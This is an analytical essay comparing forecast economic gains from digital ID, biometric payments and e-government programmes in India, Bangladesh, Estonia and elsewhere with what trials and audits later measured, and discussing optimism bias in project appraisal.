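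National surveys in the 2000s had put grain losses in Jharkhand at 80 to 85 percent. By early 2017, losses were down to about 20 percent in the areas that had not yet started fingerprint checks. They credited earlier reforms, including wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and better knowledge among cardholders of what the shop owed them. None of these reforms forced a choice between reducing corruption and avoiding exclusion. The surveys are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large enough to lend weight to Khera's 2013 complaint that the cost-benefit study left out alternatives to digital ID.

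Muralidharan and colleagues conceded that they should have said which results came from the lottery, but defended the rest. Shipments and leakage had held steady for months, then dropped abruptly in July 2017, while sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state didn't reconcile, showed no such drop. The fall was larger in the early areas, as expected if the stock on the books had caused it. Before reconciliation started, dealers in those areas also expected the going bribe for a ration shop licence to be 72 percent lower than dealers elsewhere did, which suggests they thought a licence would allow less theft.

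They then estimated what would have happened if each dealer had started with a clean slate instead of 11 months of missing grain, using differences in opening stocks that the lottery had created by chance. Leakage would have fallen by less, though still significantly, and households would not have suffered significant harm on average. Drèze and colleagues call this estimate very speculative. It does depend on a policy that Jharkhand did not try during the study, and on dealers behaving the same way under a gentler rule. But because the differences in opening stocks were random, the estimate deserves more weight than the critics give it.

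The two groups disagree less about the facts than about what a short, badly run reform can teach.

### Why Andhra Pradesh went better

Before Jharkhand, the same three economists had tested a biometric card called the Smartcard in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, which used it to pay pensions and job-scheme wages. A lottery set the order in which 157 sub-districts, with about 19 million people, received the new system.

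The results there were good for nearly everyone. Workers received their wages roughly six to ten days sooner. Leakage from the job scheme, which had been around 31 percent of spending, fell by about two-fifths without excluding more people. The state spent as much as before, so the recovered money went to workers.

Leakage fell by about 12 or 13 percentage points, almost exactly the 12 percent that NIPFP expected Aadhaar to recover from the same scheme. But instead of Aadhaar, Smartcards used the state's own local biometrics, one of the alternatives that Khera had said NIPFP should have compared. So the trial supports NIPFP's view of how much biometric payment could recover, though it weakens the case that a national ID was needed.

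NIPFP also left out the largest gain because it assumed no benefits to the wider economy. Reliable pay made the job scheme a better option for poor labourers, so private employers had to offer more to attract them. In a later study of the same rollout, the three economists estimated that it raised the earnings of beneficiary households by 14 percent and that 86 percent of the increase came from outside the scheme. Some of the increase was a transfer from employers to workers, but the study also found that private employment rose.

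Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two states to their aims. Andhra Pradesh introduced Smartcards to improve the service. It brought payment agents into the villages, and when a fingerprint failed, staff could take a print on paper or ask a trusted local official to vouch for the person. Jharkhand wanted to save money, and its fallback, a one-time password sent by phone, was of little use to people without a phone number linked to Aadhaar. Drèze and colleagues put more blame on the technology and prefer simple offline cards.

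The Jharkhand data give the critics' explanation little support, since the harm was no greater in places with poor connections or in shops that had to work online. Still, with two states one can't separate aims from everything else that differed. Andhra Pradesh was paying cash through new agents, while Jharkhand was handing out grain through the same dealers who had been stealing it. (A separate reform of how India sends job scheme funds to villages worked without fingerprints at all.)

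### Borrowers in Malawi

Some of the clearest evidence for biometric ID comes from a trial in Malawi, where identity was the main problem. The country had no national ID system at the time, so a farmer who defaulted on a loan could apply again under another name, and lenders could hardly threaten to refuse future credit. Giné, Goldberg and Yang fingerprinted a random group of farmers applying for loans to grow paprika and explained that the lender would now be able to recognise them.

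Repayment improved only among the farmers most likely to default. These farmers also took smaller loans and put more of the inputs they bought into the paprika crop. Putting more inputs into the crop could increase output, whereas better repayment alone only moves money from borrower to lender.

Fingerprinting worked because the threat behind it was credible. In Jharkhand, there was no such threat until the government began to act on the fingerprint machines' records.

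### Official savings totals

Officials and development agencies have since published savings far larger than anything the trials measured. Cooking gas is the best documented case. India subsidised gas for households but not for businesses, which created a black market. In 2013 the government began charging everyone the market price for cylinders and paying the subsidy into customers' bank accounts. Muralidharan and colleagues cite Barnwal (2019), who found that fake accounts were the main route to the black market and that the new system reduced diversion by 15 to 19 percent. ID checks are well suited to catching fake accounts, but a reduction of that size would save 10 percent of the whole subsidy, as NIPFP assumed, only if more than half of all subsidised gas had been diverted.

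The government credited the reform with a large fall in its subsidy bill. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined the figures in 2016. The government had spent about 23,300 crore rupees less between April and December 2015 than in the same months of 2014. The auditor attributed only about 1,760 crore of this, under 8 percent, to customers buying fewer subsidised cylinders. The rest came from lower world oil prices, which had reduced the subsidy on each cylinder. Even the 8 percent includes savings from households that voluntarily gave up their subsidy after a government campaign.

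The World Bank made a different mistake when its *World Development Report 2016* said that Aadhaar could save India $11 billion a year, more than twice the benefit NIPFP had projected for 2020–21. Drèze and Khera traced the number to a paper that gave it as the total value of the payments concerned. Aadhaar could have saved that much only if all the money was being lost to leakage.

The Indian government's own count of savings keeps growing, and in April 2025 it publicised a report that put cumulative savings from direct transfers at 348,000 crore rupees. That is about three times the total NIPFP had projected for its eleven-year period, though the official count covers more programmes and includes years of inflation. More than half of the reported savings, about 185,000 crore, came from food rations, for which NIPFP had projected about 47,000 crore.

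Much of the official total comes from multiplying the number of names officials have removed from their lists by the benefit each would have drawn, which assumes that every removed name was a fraud. In 2017, Jharkhand's government cancelled between 300,000 and 1.16 million ration cards because they had not been linked to Aadhaar, and listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. According to Drèze and colleagues, the trial's survey showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest. Because the government stopped paying for these households' grain, this method counts their lost rations as savings.

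## Did e-government raise revenue and cut costs as promised?

The best-known savings totals for online government count people's time as well as money. *The Benefits of Digital Public Infrastructure* (New America, 2021) lists two of the most quoted, that Estonia's digital state saves the equivalent of 2 percent of GDP a year and that Bangladesh's online services have saved citizens nearly 2 billion days and over $8 billion.

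### Estonia's 2 percent

Sources attribute the same 2 percent to different causes. New America credits X-Road, the system through which Estonian databases exchange information. e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital services, credits digital signatures. In 2019 the consultancy PwC credited online public services in general, according to Fintech Baltic.

The 2 percent figure probably began as an estimate of time saved. ACT Global, citing e-Estonia, says electronic signatures save the average citizen five days a year, which is 2 percent of a working year of about 250 days. A speaker's slides on the website of Camacol, Colombia's construction chamber, also describe the 2 percent as saved time.

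Five saved days amount to 2 percent of GDP only if everyone, including pensioners, spends the saved time working. The saving also depends on how many documents people would have signed on paper. If a firm signs 100 documents a month online but would have signed only 40 on paper, it saves time on 40.

New America also credits X-Road with saving 844 working years annually. Estonia has nearly 700,000 workers, so that is about 0.1 percent of the country's working time, far less than the 2 percent credited to the same system. e-Estonia's presentations give higher figures for data exchange, more than 1,000 years in one and more than 2,000 in another, but even 2,000 years is only about 0.3 percent.

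An estimate for Kyrgyzstan, which built its data exchange on X-Road, is of similar size. *Building Open Digital States*, a set of country studies by Kapur and LaForge for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, reports that the system saved citizens 21 million hours and about $19 million in 2024 by sparing them travel and paper certificates. That is three hours per person and roughly 0.1 percent of GDP. Nobody measured the savings against a comparison group, but three hours a year is at least a believable amount of time for a person to spend fetching certificates.

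### Bangladesh's 2 billion days

The Bangladeshi figure comes from a2i, a government programme that UNDP supports. The programme compares the time, cost and number of visits a service requires before and after it goes online, then multiplies the savings by the number of times people use the service. According to South-South Galaxy, a UN site for sharing development projects, "time" includes travel, waiting and the time the office takes to process the request.

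Even the currency is uncertain. a2i's web page *Ideas that make us Ecstatic* gives the saving as 8.14 billion taka, which was a little under $100 million in 2021. Taka is probably a mistake, because it would value each avoided visit at about 10 US cents, and a2i describes these as trips to a district office 40 kilometres away. But the dollar figure doesn't fit the programme's other totals either.

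Those totals appear in several places. *Digital Economy of Bangladesh and SDGs*, a 2017 presentation by Uddin, a2i's head of results, gives a total for 2016 and a projection for 2021. A later presentation for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) gives another total. An article by a2i's data officer covers the period up to December 2022, and the programme's home page, *Smart Bangladesh is prosperous, equitable and caring*, shows a later running total.

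| Total | Days saved | Money saved | Money per day saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin, saved in 2016 | 1 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.51 |
| Uddin, projected for 2021 | 8 billion | $11.5 billion | $1.44 |
| New America, March 2021 | Nearly 2 billion | Over $8 billion | About $4.20 |
| UN DESA presentation | 12.2 billion | $16.6 billion | $1.36 |
| a2i, to December 2022 | 16.8 billion | $21.9 billion | $1.30 |
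| a2i, later total | 21.2 billion | $30.5 billion | $1.44 |

The programme exceeded its projection of 8 billion days by about half, according to its own before-and-after method. The projection came from the same method, so an error in the method would affect both figures.

The totals also grow too fast to measure time people saved. By June 2022 the figure was more than 12 billion workdays, according to a mid-term evaluation for UNDP by Rahman, Osman and Sahan. If New America's figure for March 2021 was right, Bangladesh's roughly 70 million workers would have gained an average of about 140 days each in 15 months. More likely, a2i added services to the list or changed its calculations. For December 2022, GovInsider's *From aspiration to agency* gives 19 billion workdays, while a2i's data officer gives 16.8 billion. The Daily Messenger reported the 16.8 billion as savings in 2022 alone, which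 would be 240 days per worker.

Most of the days saved can't have been days of lost work. For example, the World Economic Forum's *How Bangladesh is seizing the opportunities of e-governance* (2020) reports that a pension application now takes 8 days instead of 28. The applicant benefits from getting an answer 20 days sooner, but would not have spent those 20 days queuing. The programme's own dollar figures also support this. Rahman and colleagues explain that the money includes both lower direct costs and the value of people's time. Yet it comes to less than $1.50 for each day saved, and a day labourer in Bangladesh earns several times that.

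A narrower a2i study, made with the financial inclusion group CGAP, gives a more realistic estimate of the time saved. According to Uddin's slides, paying welfare allowances digitally could cut the time recipients spend from 157 million to 66 million hours, and their visits from 75 million to 14 million. That is about an hour and a half per visit avoided. At that rate, avoiding the 12.7 billion visits that a2i counts up to December 2022 would have saved about 2.4 billion eight-hour days, a seventh of a2i's total. Trips to a district office take longer than collecting an allowance, so the true figure could be a few times higher. The same study projected that the government's own costs would fall by only 10 percent, from $152 million to $137 million.

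Such totals can be misrepresented when others repeat them. Rahman and colleagues, for example, attribute the 12 billion workdays to the myGov website and the 333 telephone helpline. But people had made only 2.4 million applications through myGov and used the helpline about 3.4 million times, so each use would have saved more than 2,000 workdays. The total clearly covers the whole programme. They also present the $16 billion as the return on a2i's $70 million budget, though the ministries that run the services also had costs.

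The programme's claim that it cut visits by 85 percent across all its services is also in doubt. At its walk-in Digital Centres, visits fell by just over 17 percent and costs by 16 percent, according to a UNDP report that DIAL (2024) cites. Research by the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a think tank in Dhaka, found that people who apply online still go to government offices to hand in papers, sign, pay or collect certificates, the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin reported in August 2026.

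A task force appointed by Bangladesh's interim government reached a harsher verdict. It concluded that claims of digital progress, including cost savings, relied heavily on unverified or inflated statistics and that a2i was built on promotional metrics, according to Capital FM's *Govt white paper exposes corruption, political capture behind Digital Bangladesh drive*. The task force was judging an ousted government's record, so its conclusions need checking too. BSS's *ICT Division's white paper published* (2026) announced on 8 January that the document was on the government's website. The Daily Star's *Govt takes down ICT white paper from official website* reports that the government later removed it, which makes those conclusions harder to check.

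### Why saved time isn't GDP

Analysts usually value saved time by multiplying the hours by a wage. In an invented example, a widow no longer has to collect her allowance in person, which saves her three hours and a 50-taka bus fare. At a wage of 500 taka for an eight-hour day, three hours are worth about 190 taka, so an analyst would record a gain of 240 taka.

If she rests, GDP doesn't rise, and it may fall because she no longer buys the bus ticket. If she finds three hours of paid work, GDP may rise by 190 taka or a little more. She is better off either way, and a government has good reason to care about that. But the 240 taka measures her convenience, so adding up billions of such gains doesn't forecast national income.

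Time that firms save is closer to output, because a business pays for its employees' hours. Time that officials save matters for the budget only if the government employs fewer people or gives those officials other useful work.

### Better contractors at the same price

Governments expect some of their largest savings from procurement. New America reports an estimate by Ukraine's economy ministry that corruption and collusion had cost the country about 20 percent of its procurement budget. It adds that an online platform cut those losses by 46 percent, which implies savings of about 9 percent of the budget.

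*Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) looked for such savings in public works contracts. Indian states and Indonesian provinces had moved their tenders online at different times, so the paper compared changes in contracts where electronic tendering had started with changes where it hadn't.

A study of online tendering in India and Indonesia found no evidence that governments paid lower prices, but it did find better work. In India, the average quality of rural roads, as rated by independent inspectors, improved. In Indonesia, contractors finished with fewer delays. Winning bidders were also more likely to come from outside the region, which suggests that putting tenders online brought in better contractors who had previously not known about the work or had been kept out.

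The timing of adoption was not random, so states that adopted early may have been improving their roads in other ways. Still, the result fits poorly with a forecast based on price cuts. A finance ministry checking its budget would conclude that the reform had saved nothing, even though the roads would need fewer repairs in later years.

Moving tenders online doesn't prevent officials from buying the wrong things. Bangladesh's task force examined more than 600,000 electronic tenders and reported that groups of vendors, consultants and officials had manipulated tenders. It also reported that the government had paid two to four times the world price for some equipment. An official can help a favoured vendor win an open online auction by writing the specification to suit that vendor.

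### Tax filing in Tajikistan

In *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022) tested whether electronic tax filing raises revenue. They ran a randomized trial in Tajikistan, where firms that file on paper deal with tax officials face to face, and gave some firms training and practical help to file electronically.

Electronic filing cut the time firms spent on their tax obligations by 40 percent but did not change the average amount they paid in tax or bribes, so a forecast of higher revenue would have been wrong.

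The average combined two large effects in opposite directions. Firms that had been more likely to evade tax paid twice as much once they filed electronically, probably because they could no longer collude with officials. Firms that had been less likely to evade paid less tax and fewer bribes than before, which suggests that officials had been making them pay too much.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose 30 evading firms each pay $100 in tax and 70 honest firms each pay $300. If the evaders' payments double, the treasury gains $3,000. If the honest firms' payments fall by $43 each, it loses about the same amount. The tax system becomes much fairer, but total revenue barely changes.

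The effect of electronic filing on revenue therefore depends on the mix of firms. It could raise a good deal of money where most firms evade tax with an official's help. If officials mostly extort money from firms that comply, it could lower revenue and still be a good reform.

Benin's experience suggests that making payment easier isn't enough. The country uses X-Road to link records of vehicle registration, tax and insurance. *Assessing the Socioeconomic Impacts of Digital Public Infrastructure*, a Global Development Network report on three pilot studies, finds that processing times fell by more than 70 percent. In 2025, owners paid the vehicle tax through the system for 42,663 vehicles, only 12.8 percent of those registered. These payments brought in between 853 million and 2.56 billion CFA francs (very roughly $1.5 million to $4.5 million). The pilot ended in March 2025, so the count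 may cover only part of the year, and without an equivalent figure for earlier years there is no way to tell how much of the revenue was new.

*Does E-Government Improve Government Capacity?* (Kochanova, Hasnain and Larson, 2020) is the broadest comparison, using data from many countries. It found that electronic filing lowered tax compliance costs, with firms spending less time preparing and paying taxes and receiving fewer visits from officials. The evidence on revenue was weaker. Electronic procurement increased the number of firms competing for government contracts only in richer countries with better institutions. Forecasts for poor countries often have to take their assumptions from those richer countries, even though the results may not carry over.

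### Bihar's payment reform

The largest measured saving came from changing how the government released money. Under India's rural job scheme, village councils in Bihar used to receive money in advance and account for it later, which made it easy to claim wages for people who had done no work.

*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of an alternative. The state randomly chose 69 of 195 sub-districts in an area with about 33 million rural people. Village officials in the chosen sub-districts had to enter workers' names and the amounts owed to them in an online system, which then released the money to pay them.

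Spending on the scheme fell by 24 percent. Household surveys found that employment on the scheme did not fall and may have risen slightly, so the money saved had not been reaching workers. The official database also contained fewer fake households, and the personal wealth of programme officials fell by 10 percent.

That saving is twice the 12 percent that NIPFP had expected Aadhaar to recover from the same scheme, and Bihar achieved it without using fingerprints. The trial doesn't directly test NIPFP's national figure, because it took place in one state where theft was common. As with Aadhaar, the saving was mainly a transfer, in this case from officials to the treasury.

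Workers were paid no more than before, and payments took longer to arrive. Bihar had ended the reform by the spring of 2013, after about six months, but India later adopted a similar system nationwide, and Banerjee and colleagues found a lasting 19 percent reduction in spending. A forecaster who looked only at Bihar in 2013 would have missed these later results.

### Phone calls in Telangana

The cheapest reform was monitoring by telephone. In 2018 the state of Telangana gave nearly $1 billion to 5.7 million farmers. Officials in randomly chosen areas learned that the state would judge their performance by calling farmers and asking whether the money had come. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Weaver, 2021) evaluated the monitoring.

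The number of farmers who didn't receive their money fell by 7.8 percent. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. The state spent more because more farmers were paid, so an analyst who judged digital reforms by treasury savings would have counted this one as a loss.

The calls gave supervisors information they could act on, and officials knew it. Khan, in BIGD's *Digitalization and Development* (BRAC University, 2025), argues that information improves services mainly where a working system of enforcement already exists. Bangladesh's online land registration illustrates the problem. GovInsider reports that it cut the time to transfer a plot from 60 to 28 days, but Khan finds that better-off people can speed up their own applications and that whoever registers first has an advantage in any later dispute. The time saved may greatly benefit the person who registers first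 while a poorer neighbour loses the land.

### The newest evaluations

For GDN's pilot in Bangladesh, *The Impact of Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Interventions* (Raihan, Prima and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to compare 6,380 people who had used online government services with similar people who hadn't. Users scored 4.8 points higher on a 100-point index of socioeconomic status, which the researchers interpret as an effect of using the services.

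That is hard to accept because the index includes education and ownership of phones and computers, which people need before they can use an online service. The researchers matched people by characteristics such as age, sex and location, but not by schooling, even though 32 percent of users had a degree-level education and only 2 percent had no education. The gap was 5.3 points before matching and barely changed afterward.

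They also found that places with more digital use were brighter at night. But the satellite images they describe end in 2018, five years before the survey, so the use they measured can't have caused the brightness. In a third analysis, of 142 countries, a 1 percent higher score on the UN's e-government index was associated with about 0.48 percent more GDP, holding capital and labour constant. Bangladesh's score rose from 0.28 in 2014 to 0.66 in 2024. If the relation were causal, that rise alone would have raised the country's GDP by about 50 percent.

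In the Ethiopian pilot, the economy did better in periods when the e-government index rose. But conflict and internet shutdowns pushed the index down, and conflict would have hurt the economy even if e-government had been unaffected. GDN describes the pilots as largely correlational and notes that the teams had less than 39 weeks. The pilots may be most useful as preparation for better studies, such as one proposed for Benin in which some districts would get new features before others.

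The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open-source systems, commissioned Kapur and LaForge's country studies, and the two researchers acknowledge that evidence is limited. One of their larger figures is a projection that a new payment system in the Philippines will cost at least 90 percent less over ten years than the existing commercial one. This is a saving on the cost of running the system, which may be too small an item to affect the national economy. They also link Rwanda's health information system, in place since 2012, to a fall in maternal deaths that they measure from 2010.

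### Do most e-government projects fail?

In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester estimated that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 percent were partial failures and 15 percent were successes. A total failure was a system that was never put into use or was abandoned immediately. A partial failure missed major goals or had significant undesirable results. In a success, most of the groups involved achieved their main goals without such results.

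Heeks based the estimate on earlier surveys, practitioners' opinions and reports on some 40 cases. It was a reasonable first attempt, but the cases weren't a random sample of projects, and other experts could have sorted them differently. Others have since cited the percentages without those qualifications.

The middle category is also very wide. Tajikistan's electronic filing would be a partial failure if its goal was to raise revenue, but a success if its goal was to save firms time. Bihar's reform greatly reduced theft, but it delayed workers' pay and lasted six months. It could count as a partial or even a total failure, yet a version of it was adopted nationwide.

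Newer data don't confirm Heeks's 35 percent failure rate. The World Bank's evaluators have rated most of its projects with large digital components as at least moderately satisfactory. But they judge projects against the objectives set for them, and projects that win World Bank funding have more money and supervision than most. Neither Heeks's figures nor the World Bank's ratings establish a failure rate for e-government as a whole. Heeks's broader point, that most projects fail to deliver something important they promised, is easier to defend and more consistent with the trial results than the savings totals are.

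The UNDP evaluation of a2i shows that a project's reported progress depends on what it counts. The programme had 33 numerical targets. Halfway through its five years, it reported reaching at least half of the target on 15 of them and less than 10 percent on six. These shares overstate its progress because they include what existed at the start. The programme reported reaching 94 percent of its target for connecting government offices to the national web portal, but 32,000 of the 36,000 offices were connected before it began. It had connected 1,833 of the remaining 4,000, or 46 percent. Rahman and colleagues rated progress on most targets as satisfactory. None of the 33 targets measured how many people could complete a transaction without going to an office.

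## Which steps of these forecasts fail most often?

The table compares ten claims from the preceding sections with what researchers have since measured. "Blank" means the measurement is missing, and "due 2030" means the claim's date has not arrived.

| Claim | Adoption | Gain per user | New output or transfer | Costs omitted | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, digital finance: 6% more GDP by 2025 | 57% of the assumed rise in accounts by 2024 | Unclear: link with growth fades with controls | Counts recovered leakage as output | Phone coverage, ID systems | Blank: GDP baseline unknown |
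| McKinsey, digital ID: value equal to 6% of GDP in 2030 | Due 2030 | Blank | No allowance for transfers | Blank | Due 2030 |
| UNDP, finance: 1–1.4% of GDP by 2030 | Due 2030 | Blank | Not shown for credit | Blank | Due 2030 |
| GSMA, Ethiopia: $5.3 billion if 60% of adults use mobile money by 2030 | 9.5% in 2024 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Due 2030 |
| NASSCOM, India: 2.9–4.2% of GDP by 2030 | Due 2030 | Blank | A share of GDP, not an increase | Blank | Blank: no counterfactual |
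| NIPFP, rations: 12.5% of grain recovered | Faster than assumed | Nothing from fingerprint checks; 15% while the state used the records | Transfer | Exclusion, extra trips | 0%, or about 40% over a year |
| NIPFP, job scheme: 12% of wages recovered | Faster than assumed | 12–13 points in Andhra Pradesh, 24% in Bihar, both without Aadhaar | Transfer, plus higher private wages | Exclusion | Blank: Aadhaar itself untested |
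| NIPFP, cooking gas: 10% of the subsidy recovered | Faster than assumed | Diversion fell 15–19% | Transfer | Blank | Blank: total diversion unknown |
| World Bank, Aadhaar: $11 billion a year | Blank | Assumes that all the payments were leaking | Transfer | Blank | Blank |
| a2i, Bangladesh: 8 billion days saved by 2021 | Blank | Counts waiting for a decision as time saved | Mostly not output | Ministries' own spending | About 150%, on a2i's own count |

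The step from savings to new output has the worst record, since none of the ten claims came with a measured figure for it. NIPFP didn't need one, because it was calculating a return to the treasury. Comparing that saving with GDP is misleading, because the saving doesn't measure new output.

Adoption depended on whether officials or users made the decision. Indian officials could attach Aadhaar numbers to welfare accounts themselves, and did so faster than NIPFP had assumed. Where people had to choose a service for themselves, as in Mexico, Pakistan and Ethiopia, adoption fell far short of forecasts. Forecasts of the gain per user were too high in some places and too low in others. The gain ranged from nothing in Jharkhand to double the assumed saving in Bihar.

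Only the ration claim has an independent estimate of how much of the forecast gain was realized, and that estimate uses one state to represent India. The 40 percent figure assumes that leakage stayed lower for all four months of the policy, then spreads the reduction over a year. Every GDP claim either has no such estimate or is not yet due, so the largest figures have the least evidence for or against them.

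### Full adoption and idle accounts

An estimate of potential gains is based on a maximum level of adoption, such as 91 percent of adults having accounts. The headline omits that condition, and readers take the figure as a prediction.

A planner can correct for this by estimating the probability that a country achieves the full potential gain. If that probability is one in five, and the country would otherwise get half the gain, the expected gain is 60 percent of the potential (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50). The estimate may well be wrong, but even a rough one is better than the 100 percent that readers otherwise assume.

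Counting access as use is a separate error. A country can reach the ceiling on access and still miss the forecast gain if many accounts are unused, as in India. Registrations are a tempting measure because providers publish them and the totals only go up, whereas the number of people who used a service last month is harder to find and can fall.

### Savings that someone else loses

The quickest way to tell whether a gain is a transfer is to ask whether someone else had the money before. If so, the forecaster needs separate evidence that recovering it adds to output.

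A related error is to credit one tool with preventing an entire loss that has many causes. NIPFP avoided the worst of this by counting only the grain that went to ghost cards, but its rate was still about four times the share of fake cards in the Jharkhand survey. A forecaster who started from the full 58 percent that went astray would have been wrong by a factor of about 19. A better procedure is to list the ways money or grain disappears, count only those the tool blocks, and subtract what other reforms would have fixed anyway.

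### Forecasters with a stake

The body that issues Aadhaar paid for the study of Aadhaar's benefits, the GSMA represents the companies that sell mobile money, and a2i counts its own savings. Interested parties also assess ordinary development projects. According to slides on the World Bank's experience published by Development Asia (2014), a project's sponsors or their consultants carry out the economic analysis, have at most 20 days to prepare it, and make optimistic assumptions without learning from past projects.

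A sponsor's stake in the result is a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. NIPFP's estimate for the job scheme proved much better than its estimate for rations, though both had the same sponsor. The stake probably affected NIPFP's choice of question more than its figures. A sponsor wants to know whether its own programme is worth the money, and has little reason to ask whether a cheaper one would give a better return.

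### When forecasters aim too low

M-PESA signed up about 70 percent of Kenyan adults in four years. The payment data behind McKinsey's digital finance estimate ended in 2014, before UPI and Pix existed, so no extrapolation from those data could have included them. But most UPI payments are small, so its rapid growth contributed less to the forecast gains than headlines suggest.

Unplanned uses are even harder to foresee. M-PESA began as a pilot for repaying microfinance loans, but customers used it to send money to each other. Forecasters also missed side effects, such as the insurance that M-PESA gave families and the higher private-sector wages in Andhra Pradesh.

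Nobody can list unplanned uses in advance, so a forecast that adds up known uses will always leave some out. But adding a standard amount for them would be a mistake. All these examples come from systems that succeeded, and when few people join a system, nobody gets the chance to find new uses for it.

### Are digital programmes unusual?

The World Bank estimates a project's economic rate of return before approving it, and for many projects estimates it again when construction is finished, usually five to ten years later. *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (Pohl and Mihaljek 1992) compared the two estimates for 1,015 projects, most of them in farming, transport and energy. The average fell from 22 percent before approval to 16 percent after construction, and the estimate for one Indian seed project fell from 158 to 11 percent. The second estimate was below 10 percent, the Bank's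 usual minimum for approval, for a quarter of the projects, and zero or less for 8 percent of them.

The two figures were only loosely related. The best-fitting line was:

later return = 5.88 + 0.44 × promised return

Projects forecast to return 10 percent returned about 10 percent on average, and those forecast to return 30 percent returned 19 percent. Applying the same linear relationship to Aadhaar would reduce the 52.85 percent return that NIPFP calculated to about 29 percent. This is an extrapolation, because nine in ten of these projects had forecasts between 10 and 40 percent and none was a digital ID. The result is still close to the 35 percent obtained by correcting only NIPFP's ration figures.

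The forecast return explained only 19 percent of the variation in later returns. In countries with enough data, Pohl and Mihaljek added inflation, delays, commodity prices, price controls, income and literacy, but even with hindsight could explain only 24 percent. Construction costs did not cause the average shortfall, because projects cost 6 percent less than expected after adjusting for inflation. Projects took six years to build instead of four, but the delays had no clear effect on returns. The later returns are also partly forecasts, since most of a road's or a dam's benefits come after it opens.

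The World Bank's evaluators found in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (2010) that appraisals still assumed everything would go according to plan. Assuming full adoption is one case of this error. Staff told the evaluators that the analysis usually came after the decision to go ahead, which put pressure on analysts to support that decision. The share of projects with an estimated return had fallen from 70 percent in 1970 to 25 percent in 2008. The evaluators suggested assuming that a new project will do as well as similar past projects did on average, unless its design justifies a different figure.

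Later evidence is more favorable to forecasters. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) examined 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank and two regional development banks, with completion reports from 2000 to 2024. For the World Bank's road projects, the average forecast return was 35.6 percent and the average actual return was 37.6 percent. For its rail, port and airport projects, the forecast was 29.9 percent and the actual return was 29.0 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. The projects ran about two years late and cost about 11 percent more than planned, but traffic was somewhat higher than expected.

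This is evidence against the idea that forecasts for development projects are always too high, but the sample may be skewed. The World Bank's evaluators had found that staff were less likely to recalculate the return when a project had gone badly. Parra López checked this against the Bank's ratings and found that the rail, port and airport projects with both a forecast and a recalculated return had better ratings than the Bank's average, so the true record for these types of project is probably a little worse than these projects' results. Road projects showed no such difference.

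Parra López credits the banks' accuracy to a division of work in which the borrowing government promotes the project and the bank appraises it, then must estimate the return again at the end. Governments that appraise their own projects do worse. In a French review that Parra López cites, 10 of 13 transport projects fell short of their expected returns, and five had negative returns. Most of the digital claims in the table are closer to the French arrangement, since the sponsor or its allies produced the figure and nobody had to check it later. Transport also has an advantage over digital programmes because the standard spreadsheets for transport projects already include a comparison with what would happen without the project, according to the World Bank's evaluators.

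### Passengers who never arrived

The best-known evidence that forecasts are too optimistic comes from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) collected data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and divided actual costs or benefits by the estimates made when the government decided to build. They usually measured benefits by first-year use, such as the number of passengers, so their benefit results are closest to the adoption step in a digital forecast.

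Rail projects attracted 34 percent fewer passengers than forecast, and bus rapid transit (buses on their own lanes) fell short by 58 percent. Forecasts for bridges, buildings, power plants and roads were fairly accurate on average. Across all project types, first-year use was 94 percent of the estimate. Costs were a bigger problem, with average overruns of 24 percent for roads, 40 percent for rail and 85 percent for dams. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that a typical benefit-cost ratio is 50 to 200 percent too high.

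Digital finance shows a similar pattern in usage. A new road usually serves people who already drive, so planners can count them beforehand. A rail line or busway depends on people changing how they travel, just as a mobile wallet depends on them changing how they pay. This is only an analogy, because the sample contains no IT projects. The conclusion about benefit-cost ratios is also less certain than the data on passengers and costs, because it treats first-year usage as a proxy for all later benefits and only 327 of the 2,062 projects had data on both costs and benefits.

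Some projects also deliver far greater benefits than forecast. A light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than planned, but its benefits were 158 percent higher than planned. Extra benefits made up for extra costs in about a fifth of projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the gains from these projects did not make up for the shortfalls in the other four-fifths.

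### Why chosen projects disappoint

Flyvbjerg has argued that promoters mislead the public on purpose. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Optimism bias in project appraisal*, showed that the same pattern can arise when every forecaster is honest and forecasts are right on average, as long as governments choose projects partly based on the forecasts.

Suppose ten projects will each return 10 percent, and forecasters' estimates range from 4 to 16 percent, averaging 10. A minister picks the three projects with the highest estimates, 14, 15 and 16 percent. All three return 10 percent, and an auditor who sees only those three concludes that forecasters overestimate returns by half.

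Eliasson and Fosgerau tested the size of this effect on 461 road and rail proposals in Sweden. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors that averaged zero, and picked the 100 proposals with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the typical error was 30 percent, the chosen projects' benefits and costs both turned out about 15 percent worse than estimated. When it was 50 percent, they turned out about 30 percent worse. A stricter approval standard widened the gap between estimates and results, because a project then needed a larger favorable error to pass. The chosen projects were still much better than a random selection, so the forecasts were useful despite their errors.

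This also offers another explanation for the development banks' good record. Their transport projects had forecast returns far above the 12 percent that the banks commonly required, so most would have been approved even if random error had lowered their estimates, and selection did little to favor overestimates. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't separate them. However, Parra López found a sign of random error. Projects that had only just cleared the required return tended to do better than expected, and the shortfalls were concentrated among those with the highest forecasts.

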